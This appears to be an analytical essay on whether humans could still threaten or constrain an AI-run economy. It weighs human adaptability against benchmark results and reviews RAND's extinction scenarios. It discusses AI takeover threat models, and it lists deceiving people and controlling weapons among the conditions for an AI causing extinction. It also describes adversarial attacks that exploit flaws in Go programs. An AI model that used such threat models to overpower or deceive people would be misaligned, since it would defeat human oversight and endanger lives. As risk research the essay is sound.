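# Whether people could remain a threat or a limit to a system run by machines

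## The two claims and what would count as being right

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether people could still threaten AI systems that came to run most of an economy, or at least hold them in check. Some think people always could, because humans are numerous, live almost everywhere on land and cope well with conditions they weren't prepared for. Others think that capable enough machines could stop human resistance before it got going, or grow until resistance made no difference.

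A *machine-run system* is an economy, infrastructure or organisation in which AI systems make the working decisions instead of people. In a machine-run power grid, for example, software schedules repairs, buys fuel and decides which districts lose supply in a shortage. Neither side's claim requires a robot uprising, since ordinary commercial competition could produce such a system. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how this could happen on a large scale. A company that replaces its employees with AIs gains an advantage over its competitors, which then have reason to do the same. Eventually, AIs may largely run the economy while people depend on them for basic needs. Part of the company's advantage comes from *copies*, separate running instances of the same AI model that can each work on their own task at any hour.

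Those who expect people to keep some influence over a machine-run system tend to rely on two claims. The *threat claim* is that people can always remain a security risk to the system or a constraint on it. The *adaptability claim*, offered as the reason for the threat claim, is that humans are always the most adaptable agents.

A *security risk* is an agent able to damage the system or take it over, whether or not it tries. By this definition, a locksmith who has no wish to burgle anyone is still a security risk to the houses on his street. A *constraint* is something the system must take into account and that changes how it acts. A union that has never called a strike is a constraint if the employer sets wages with a possible strike in mind. *Adaptability* is how quickly and how widely an agent learns to act well in situations nothing prepared it for.

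*Resistance* means any deliberate human effort to stop, damage or redirect the system, from refusing work to armed attack. *Neutralising* resistance means making it ineffective. The system could do this by killing the people who might resist, but also by confining, closely watching, persuading or paying them, or by outgrowing their ability to affect it.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning from adaptability to threat goes like this:

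1. People are always better than machines at adapting to new situations.
2. People are too numerous and too dispersed for the system to remove them.
3. The system needs people, or people can hurt it.
4. The system cannot neutralise people in time.
5. Therefore people always keep a lasting advantage over the system, and remain a security risk or a constraint to it.

The premises about dispersal, need and neutralisation are empirical. They concern things like weapons, geography, supply chains and speed, and each is either true or false for a given system at a given date. The premise about adaptability is partly empirical, since one can compare people with today's machines. But tests of today's machines cannot settle either that premise or the conclusion, because both contain the word "always" and so cover all future machines.

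The word "always" in the conclusion raises a further problem, because adaptability alone does not justify it. Suppose that people remained the most adaptable agents forever, but that engineers one day built *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machinery that could keep running and reproduce if every human died. The system would then no longer need people, and if people had also lost the means to hurt it, the argument would fail. So the premises about need and neutralisation must also hold at every date, and people who make the argument seldom say so.

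Some economists and AI researchers reject the adaptability premise, or at least deny that it will hold permanently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) places one of the last human advantages in situations of deep uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities, but calls that advantage "strictly provisional". *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) goes further and claims that an AI could change itself in hours by as much as biological evolution might manage in hundreds of thousands of years. That comparison overstates the gap, because people adapt mainly by learning and copying one another, which is much faster than evolution. Still, both works treat the human lead as something that could end, and if it ever does, the claim of "always" is false.

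It is also unclear how much the argument depends on human superiority. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives the example of a virus that destroys a large organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense, but it only has to beat one defence. Either claim could therefore be true and the other false. People might stay dangerous to a system that adapts better than they do, as long as it had one weakness within their reach, and a system might overwhelm people while remaining worse than they are at most kinds of learning.

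### Four outcomes that are easy to run together

"Humans would still matter" can mean at least four things: that some people survive, that people can harm the system, that people limit what it does, or that people regain control of it. An argument for one of these is often mistaken for an argument for another.

The first claim is about survival. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen lethal to 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a few thousand survivors on a remote island, with no way of reaching a power station or a data centre, would be no danger to a system run by machines.

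The ability to harm a system also does not imply the ability to limit it. A wasp can sting a man who is building a road without stopping the work. Critch and Krueger observe that non-human animals cannot contend with the industrial expansion of humans, although many animals can kill a person.

People might also limit a system without regaining control of it. Suppose the people of a river valley persuade a machine-run construction industry to build around them. They are a constraint because they change how the industry acts, but it keeps building everywhere else. To regain control, they would need to be able to stop or reverse the building.

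The four do not form a simple ranking, though. A protected newt can't hurt anyone, but it can force a developer to move a road because the law gives it a standing it could never win for itself. Similarly, people might constrain a machine-run system only because its designers built in some regard for them. That constraint would last only as long as the regard did, and people would have no *leverage*, meaning the ability to get concessions because the other side would lose something by refusing or attacking.

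Survival with none of the other three is a form of *disempowerment*, in which people are alive but no longer have effective influence over what happens to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme version that involves no attack. Total output keeps growing, but AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford, or the economy stops maintaining the supply chains on which human life depends. The claim that humans are hard to exterminate does not rule out this outcome.

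### What would show the threat claim to be false

The clearest denial of the threat claim comes from Critch and Krueger, who coined the term *prepotent AI*. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- **At least as impactful as humanity:** the transformation would be at least as significant as everything humans have done to the planet so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
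- **Unstoppable to humanity:** no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should.

The clause about agreement is important because, without it, one could reply that people had the power to stop the system and merely failed to cooperate. Critch and Krueger suppose that people cooperate perfectly and still fail. Their term "AI system" covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, so it can include a machine-run economy.

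If prepotent AI is possible, people cannot always regain control, and the threat claim is false on its strongest reading, though it may still be true on weaker ones. Critch and Krueger specify that altering the transformation does not count as stopping it, and they allow that people facing a prepotent AI might have some ability to direct its effects. People with that ability would be a constraint on the system. They might also be able to wreck an occasional machine, which would make them a security risk by a loose enough standard. Refuting the threat claim on every reading would require a system that people could not stop, redirect or damage.

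On the weak reading, a single saboteur with bolt cutters is enough to make the threat claim true. This makes the claim very hard to refute but also of little use, since it could be true even if people had lost everything they cared about. The version worth arguing over is an intermediate one, that people could do enough damage, or withhold enough of what the system needs, to change what it does on matters important to them.

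"Always" can also be read in a stronger or weaker sense. If it covers every machine-run system that could exist, one possible counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Critch and Krueger think that a prepotent AI is probably possible in principle, mainly because they see no reason why humans, a product of evolution, should be unsurpassable at controlling their physical surroundings. They do not offer this as a forecast. If "always" covers only the systems that people will in fact build, a possible counterexample is not enough, and one has to estimate what those systems will be able to do and how much they will need people. On either reading, a good record so far is weak support for the claim. Critch and Krueger point out that an AI technology could become prepotent after its deployment, so people might for years be able to switch a system off and then lose that ability, even if no new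 system had arrived.

### Who holds which view, and how common the disagreement is

Vermeer's team at RAND started with the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe them out, but concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, not impossible. Like the argument above, their hypothesis combines adaptability with numbers and dispersal, but it is about whether people would survive, not whether they would remain a threat.

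On the other side, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if enough copies were running. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold that humanity would have no chance against a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task.

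Sceptics doubt that such an AI would win. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) argues that intelligence is not the same as power, so a superintelligence might struggle against billions of humans and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents. But if those agents do most of the restraining, people are safe only while the agents stay on their side, and human adaptability contributes little to their safety.

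In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about a statement close to the threat claim, including the word "always": "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Thirty-five per cent agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, and just one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the size of the gap is harder to dismiss.

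Field also found that the answers clustered. Respondents who thought people could always turn AIs off also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Confidence in the off switch was therefore associated with a view about machines, but Field did not ask about human adaptability.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of ratings. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists about existential risk. Of the basic disagreements, meaning those that did not derive from another, 40.1 per cent concerned what causes what, 25.7 per cent concerned forecasts and only 11.1 per cent concerned values. Six chains of reasoning relied on the idea that people cannot control or contest a far more capable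 AI, and four on the idea that people can oversee AI systems or unplug them. Only one relied on the difficulty of exterminating the human species. One host chose all the guests, so the counts don't show how common these views are more widely, but these guests disagreed much more about whether people could control AI than about whether humanity could survive it.

Survival did matter in a smaller and slower exercise. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had eleven sceptics of AI risk and eleven people worried about it spend eight weeks on each other's arguments. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists four main sources of their disagreement, including whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The institute also asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the primary force determining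 the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. People could lose that position and still be a constraint, so the sceptics were not denying the threat claim, but they were not saying it would always hold either.

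## Adaptability: what it is and whether people have the most of it

The claim that humans are the most adaptable agents could refer to genetic change over generations, cultural learning across a population, or how one agent learns a new task. People's ability to live in both the Arctic and the Sahara illustrates a different process from a child's ability to pick up a new game quickly.

Genetic change happens when people with certain inherited traits leave more descendants than others. Among peoples who kept cattle, for example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread over thousands of years. This is far too slow to help in a conflict with machines. Humans also aren't especially good at it, since bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug within a single course of treatment. If adaptability meant genetic change, the claim that people have the most of it would be false.

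In cultural learning, people copy what works from each other, improve it a little and pass it on. A body of skills may take centuries to build up this way, although a ready-made solution can spread in an afternoon. A single agent's learning takes seconds to years. The adaptability claim is about learning, so only cultural and individual learning matter for it.

Machines have rough counterparts to all three. A developer can train a new model, AI agents can leave written notes for other agents, and a single model can work out an unfamiliar task as it goes. A fair comparison has to be between counterparts. Comparing one running model with everything humanity has learned since the Stone Age would prove little, as would comparing one person at a new game with the results of a year's training in a data centre.

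### What Chollet's definition holds fixed

The most influential attempt to make such comparisons fair is *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019). It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it gets. The difficulty of generalising is, roughly, how far the situations it will face differ from those it has practised on.

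Chollet holds prior knowledge and practice fixed because a developer can otherwise raise a system's skill without improving its ability to learn. He gives the example of a program that stores past situations and, when a new one arrives, looks up the most similar. This program barely generalises, but with unlimited practice data it could master any video game. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither could have known about in advance, the more intelligent one, by Chollet's definition, is the one that ends up more skilled. This is very close to what people usually mean when they call someone adaptable.

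The definition also makes intelligence relative to a range of tasks, and Chollet thinks the human range is narrow compared with all possible tasks. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a page. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and more or less helpless in four.

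The claim that humans are the most adaptable agents is incomplete until someone specifies the tasks. For the dispute about machine-run systems, the relevant tasks include finding the weak point in unfamiliar equipment, feeding a town after deliveries stop, and deciding which strangers to trust. No existing test covers that range, so the available tests are only proxies for it, some better than others.

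### Learning a game with no instructions

People seem to learn a great deal from very little. Chollet cites an estimate that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a deep-learning model to drive a car by imitation alone, whereas most teenagers learn in tens of hours. The teenager has already spent about seventeen years watching things move, so the comparison doesn't hold experience fixed. But it helps explain why many people thought the human lead was large.

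A purer test would remove the seventeen years' advantage by using tasks that nobody has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tries to do this with 135 short computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things, then combine what it learned on the easy levels to get through the hard ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on assumptions that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals.

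The score depends on how few moves the player needs. For each level, the foundation sets a human baseline, roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished the level. It divides the baseline by the number of moves the AI system made and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves and a system takes 20, it gets 25 per cent for that level, and if it takes 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a level the system never finishes scores zero.

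The foundation reports that humans can solve all of the games, while the best AI system at the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. These figures measure different things. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had solved completely, so the 100 per cent figure for humans is partly a result of how it chose the games and does not mean that a typical person would solve every one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the selection rule makes a figure well below 100 per cent believable.

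The squaring also exaggerated how badly the machines did. A system that finished every level with four times as many moves as the baseline would score about 6 per cent, although it would have learned every game. *momom2's shortform*, a critique on a discussion forum, calls the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked the measure that gave the result they wanted. That is too harsh, since the foundation published the rule and had a reason for it. Without a penalty for wasted moves, a program could win by trying everything. Most of the systems also could not get past the opening levels, so wasted moves were only part of their failure.

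That changed within six months. The next models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September and scored 62.7 per cent under the test's standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

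Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The two scores differ because of what each harness lets the model remember. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it gets long. With this harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

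The higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with people's, since human players also kept their memories between moves, though the lower score is better for comparing different companies' models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute the record to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description of the second harness doesn't support this, since it mentions only ways of keeping and condensing what the model has already worked out. Chollet applied a different criterion to an earlier OpenAI result. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any paying user can switch on, but rejects software made for the benchmark.

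Other models have since scored highly too, which confirms that Astra's result was not a one-off. In ARC Prize's table of results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46 per cent in October 2026, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100. ARC Prize now uses both harnesses, so these figures should not be read as a rise from 62.7. The ability is still far from universal among machines. In the same table, a DeepSeek model scored 5.81 per cent in October, and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 2.82. A machine-run system that used cheap models for most of its work could therefore contain many models that learn slowly.

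### What the games leave out

The score is based only on the moves a system makes inside a game, not on its earlier experience. By Chollet's definition this is a serious omission, because a model's training is experience. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models had already trained on large amounts of material resembling its two earlier tests. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the numbers that ARC assigns to colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes it harder to practise for them but does not rule it out. Astra may have practised on thousands of similar games beforehand.

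The September result leaves open whether machines learn as efficiently as people from the same experience. But a long training period gives people little reason to count on a machine-run system being slow to respond to something new. That depends on how the system behaves when the new thing arrives.

The games are also much more orderly than the real world. ARC Prize stresses that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Nothing moves until the player does, and no opponent tries to mislead the player. A mistake wastes a few moves, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. People trying to shut down an automated port would have none of these advantages, and neither would a system trying to stop them.

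The human testers also cost less. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If adaptability includes learning cheaply, people were still well ahead in September 2026. But that lead depends on prices, which can change quickly, and a system that ran its own data centres would not pay retail prices.

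The evidence is also biased the other way, in favor of people. Test designers look for tasks that people can do and machines can't, and when machines catch up, they look for new ones. The ARC Prize Foundation says that the gap it measures keeps moving and that it needs new versions of the test to find it. Hardly anyone designs tests of what machines can learn and people can't, because, as Chollet observes, a test that no human could do would seem pointless. So a future ARC test that people pass and machines fail would show that some gap remained, but would be weak evidence of who was ahead overall.

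### Finding the weak spot in a stronger player

Even if machines learn new games faster, people might still find ways to beat them, as they have before. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a set of AI players trained on the team video game Dota 2, defeated the reigning world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it and won 42.

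Only 29 teams ever beat OpenAI Five, so at least 13 of its 42 defeats came from teams that had already beaten it. Chollet takes this as proof that the system was very brittle, because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. A handful of teams did, but fewer than one in a hundred won at all. Still, a handful might be enough to resist a machine-run system if they could tell everyone else how they did it. The 2019 system did not learn from its defeats while the matches were going on, so the winners had time to repeat their tricks.

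Researchers later studied the same kind of weakness under controlled conditions in Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, one of the strongest publicly available Go programs. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo did not change during this training, and the adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

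The adversary never became good at Go, and amateurs can beat it, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human. It won by getting KataGo to build a group of stones in a closed ring, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

This looks like very good evidence for the adaptability claim, especially as one of the researchers, a strong amateur called Kellin Pelrine, could use the trick himself. He studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his own against a KataGo player on a public server. A machine can therefore be far better than people at a task and still have a flaw that a person can exploit.

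The flaw was also hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences, each against a freshly trained adversary. KataGo's developers had trained one version on positions taken from the attack, and the new adversary won 91 per cent of games against it. A second version went through nine rounds of training in which defender and attacker took turns to improve, and the final attacker won 81 per cent. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and its adversary still won 78 per cent. Go has simple, fixed rules and a clear winner, so it should be among the easiest places to make an AI system robust.

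But professionals and amateurs had played against superhuman Go programs for years without finding the ring trick. A machine search exposed it, and people then learned it by studying the machine's games. The episode shows how useful AI can be to human attackers, but it leaves open whether people could adapt well enough without that help.

An AI system could also use this kind of search against people, looking for blind spots in a bank's procedures or in how a crowd reacts to rumours. Unlike the Go adversary, it could not play millions of games against a frozen copy of its opponent, because no such copy of human society exists. People who want to attack a machine-run system face the same obstacle unless they can obtain a copy of its models. The side that can practise in private against the other has the advantage, and that depends more on who controls the models and computers than on who learns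 faster.

### Explorers who died where other people lived

Pelrine learned his winning strategy from a computer program, and people usually adapt in a similar way, by learning solutions from others. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich (2011), in *The Cultural Niche*, argue that this is how humans came to live almost everywhere. In their view, individuals are not clever enough to work out how to survive in most of these places, but populations solve the problem over many generations, as each person copies what works and a few make small improvements.

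One of their examples is the British naval expedition that John Franklin led into the Canadian Arctic in 1845. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island, and all of the roughly 130 men died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people who had long lived in that region, knew how to sew warm clothes from caribou skin, build snow houses and catch seals at their breathing holes in the ice. Franklin's men had the same kind of brains, every reason to use them, and more than a year in the ice before they abandoned the ships, but they did not invent these techniques. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in the 1900s, he learned from the Netsilik and came home.

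Franklin's men also suffered from illness, and there may have been too many of them for the local hunting to support, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. A case from Greenland is better evidence because it involves people who already lived in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic struck an isolated group of Inuit in the north-west and killed many of the older members who knew how to make things. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, though both would have been extremely useful. They went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again.

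If Boyd and his colleagues are right, the best evidence for human adaptability comes from groups that stay in contact and have time to learn. A few scattered survivors would be much less adaptable than the species as a whole. People resisting a machine-run system would also need to tell one another what worked. Unlike the people who learned to live in the Arctic, they might have to do so over networks run by an opponent that could listen in or mislead them.

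The speed of cultural learning is harder to estimate, because people spread an existing skill much faster than they build up a new body of skill. The Netsilik way of life took many generations to invent, but Amundsen learned enough of it in two winters. People would do best against a machine-run system if some existing technique worked against it, and worst if they had to develop an entirely new way of living or fighting before the system changed.

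### What a model keeps

Language models are less adaptable than people in one way, because they normally don't keep what they learn on the job. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and then normally leaves them fixed while people use the model. Whatever the model learns on the job stays in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and is lost when the job ends unless someone has saved it. A person who spends a month learning to run a water-treatment plant still knows how to run it the next month.

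OpenAI's experiment with ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how much a model's performance suffers when it loses its earlier reasoning. The harness in use in July 2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest parts of the game record once it passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense old material instead of losing it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the amount of text it produced fell to about a sixth.

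This shows that some of what looked like an inability to learn was forgetting, which turned out to be fairly easy to reduce. A defender of the adaptability claim could also say that it proves how fragile machine learning is, since no human player needs special settings to remember the last move. OpenAI improved the model's memory within a single game, but did not give it a way to become permanently better at such games by playing them.

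Written notes can carry some knowledge from one model to another, as they do between people. Ashpreet Bedi, whose company Agno released a set of tools for this purpose, had an agent based on GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then used the manuals to score 96.42. This is the company's own result, on games that anyone can study in advance. The smaller model was also following instructions more than exploring, though human explorers such as Amundsen relied on instructions from others too.

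So far, these notes are a limited form of culture. Boyd and his colleagues describe populations that improved their techniques for centuries with nobody in charge. With machines, human engineers still set up the exchange, choose the task and start the next round of training. But once a developer has trained an improvement into a model's weights, every new copy of the model has it from the start, whereas each new generation of people has to learn to read.

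### The word "always"

Tests of today's machines cannot settle a claim about all future ones, and their results can soon go out of date. In March 2026 people were far ahead of every AI system on ARC-AGI-3, but by September Astra had overtaken the human baseline.

A long record of people staying ahead of machines would not show that their lead is permanent either. Inherited human learning ability hardly changes in a century, while developers release better models every few months. The record could support a claim about how long the lead will last, if we know how fast the models are improving.

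The claim that people will always be more adaptable than machines is justified only if there is a reason why no possible machine could learn better than a person. Chollet, who has been more sceptical than most about claims of progress towards general AI, wrote in 2019 that there is no such reason in advance of the evidence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and engineers can ignore both limits. Machines may at present lack something essential to adaptability, as some people would argue, such as a body or a stake in their own survival. But that would support the claim only if nobody could ever supply what is missing, and a robot already has a body of sorts.

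Another way to defend the claim that people are the most adaptable is to count machines as part of their adaptability. Pelrine with the adversary's game records was a better opponent than Pelrine alone, and humanity with AI may always be more adaptable than humanity without it. But this doesn't mean that humanity with AI will always be more adaptable than AI alone.

The best way to repair the claim is to replace "always" with a specific period and kind of task. It is much more plausible, for instance, that for the next ten years people will learn new physical jobs in disorderly places faster than any robot, with fewer serious mistakes. A robot can break a pump by dropping it, and it can practise a thousand times in an hour only in a simulation, which may differ from the real workshop in ways that matter. The question of dependence covers how good robots are at such work now and how much a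 machine-run system needs it.

People might also keep a lead at tasks where nobody can say exactly whether an answer is right. In its March 2026 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that the reasoning models of the time did best where they had plenty of relevant knowledge and an exact signal of success, and that human reasoning was not tied to domain knowledge in that way. If so, people might stay ahead for longer at deciding whom to trust, or at judging whether a plan is working when the results will take a year to arrive. The argument is weaker now because Astra did so well at games designed to need almost no prior knowledge. But those games tell the player when a level is complete, so Astra's results don't weaken the part of the argument about feedback.

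Even people who study the matter closely have a poor record with forecasts of this sort. ARC Prize says that before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected humans to remain more efficient in their moves than AI, because even a machine that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, frontier models either failed at a game entirely or, once they had grasped how it worked, played it about as efficiently as people. A human lead that depends on machines failing to grasp something could therefore disappear suddenly, with little warning from earlier scores.

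Anyone who revises the claim should at least specify what would prove it wrong. A test of physical work could send robots and ordinary people to buildings neither had seen, to fix a broken machine of an unfamiliar make with whatever tools were lying around. The robots' developers would not know the tasks in advance, and the scoring would count time, failed attempts and damage. If the robots matched the median person across many such jobs, the claim about physical tasks would be false. The claim about culture would need a longer trial. It would be false if a population of AI agents kept improving its methods over months and passing them on to new agents, without a human engineer choosing the lessons.

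## Whether numbers and dispersal guarantee survivors

The RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that human adaptability, numbers and dispersal rule out any scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, so the researchers looked for one.

In Scientific American, Vermeer describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to examine how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats that people often think could end the species. They counted only the death of every human, so a scenario that destroyed civilisation but left a few villages standing would not have refuted the hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to.

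### What the RAND team found

Nuclear weapons did not seem to be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, they would be too few to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team expected a cataclysm that some people would probably survive.

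The team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. They could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion: "we cannot rule out the possibility."

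The team did not think that ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would kill everyone, since people would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called deliberate heating with such gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but was unsure what an AI would contribute.

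The scenarios weakened the hypothesis, but neither clearly refuted it. It was uncertain whether everyone would die in the disease scenario and whether AI had much to do with the climate one.

The reasoning behind the hypothesis fared worse than the hypothesis itself. Dispersal protects people from harm that happens in one place, like an explosion, and from harm that has to travel from person to person. It doesn't protect them from a change to the whole atmosphere, which affects remote islands as well as cities. Numbers don't help either, because eight billion people would have no more habitable places to go than eight thousand would. People can adapt to living at the poles only while the poles remain habitable.

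The team also identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, because it would have to keep hunting survivors after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

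These are conditions for extinction, and taking control might require less. An AI that did not aim to kill everyone would not meet the first condition, but it might still take over.

### The arithmetic of survival

By Vermeer's figures, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would spare 800,000, far more than the few thousand who could revive the species. To leave only 4,000 of 8 billion people, one two-hundredth as many, a disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent.

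This calculation treats everyone as infected. Suppose instead that one person in 100,000, or 80,000 people in all, avoids infection. If the disease kills 99.99 per cent of those who catch it, the uninfected make up only about one in eleven of the survivors. If it kills everyone who catches it, they are the only survivors. The deadlier the disease, the more survival depends on isolated communities, which is why Vermeer calls reaching them the key limitation on what an AI could do.

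Isolated communities that escaped a disease would also be much better off than survivors elsewhere. Where the disease had killed 99.99 per cent of people at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, mostly strangers to one another, and about nine in ten villages of 1,000 people would have none. An island that the disease never reached would still have its farmers, midwives and boats. Who survives matters a great deal, as well as how many, as the Greenland Inuit found when they lost their kayak makers.

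In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez estimated how likely survivors of a collapse of civilisation would be to die out within about a generation. She thought extinction "fairly unlikely" with 800,000 people left, even if the catastrophe had also wrecked infrastructure and temporarily changed the climate. Survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to feed themselves, and one or two billion people already live by subsistence farming.

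Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not at some point between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. If she is right, RAND's few thousand people could revive the species, but probably wouldn't. They should be numerous enough genetically, since she puts the smallest viable population at between 100 and 1,000. The greater danger is that a small group has few other resources when a harvest fails or a storm destroys its stores. Vermeer's team similarly argues that a reduced population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

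The definition of extinction also matters. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer by the volunteer project AISafety.info, mentions a forecasting tournament that counted anything below 5,000 survivors as extinction. By that rule, humanity would be extinct if only 4,000 people remained on an archipelago, although RAND would count them as survivors with some chance of recovery.

Dispersal helps because one group's bad luck usually doesn't affect the others. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 800,000 survivors there would be only 80 such groups, and the chance would rise to 45 per cent. But 99 per cent is very pessimistic for a group of 10,000 people, so the true risks should be much lower.

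But the calculation only works if the groups fail independently, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Droughts in Peru and Mongolia may be more or less independent, but if an AI were hunting groups in both places, a method that found one would probably find the other. If there were a 20 per cent chance that an AI could find and kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 20 per cent whether there were 80 groups or 8,000. Rodriguez was studying collapse, so her figures are not estimates of the risk if something were trying to kill the survivors.

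Isolation can save people during a pandemic, but it could kill them if they keep it up for too long afterwards. Rodriguez worries that surviving groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and then become too small to last.

Still, given these numbers, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how everyone would die, not just how the power would fail and the cities would starve. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a process able to devastate the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to eliminate all the survivors.

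### Unknown means and unlimited time

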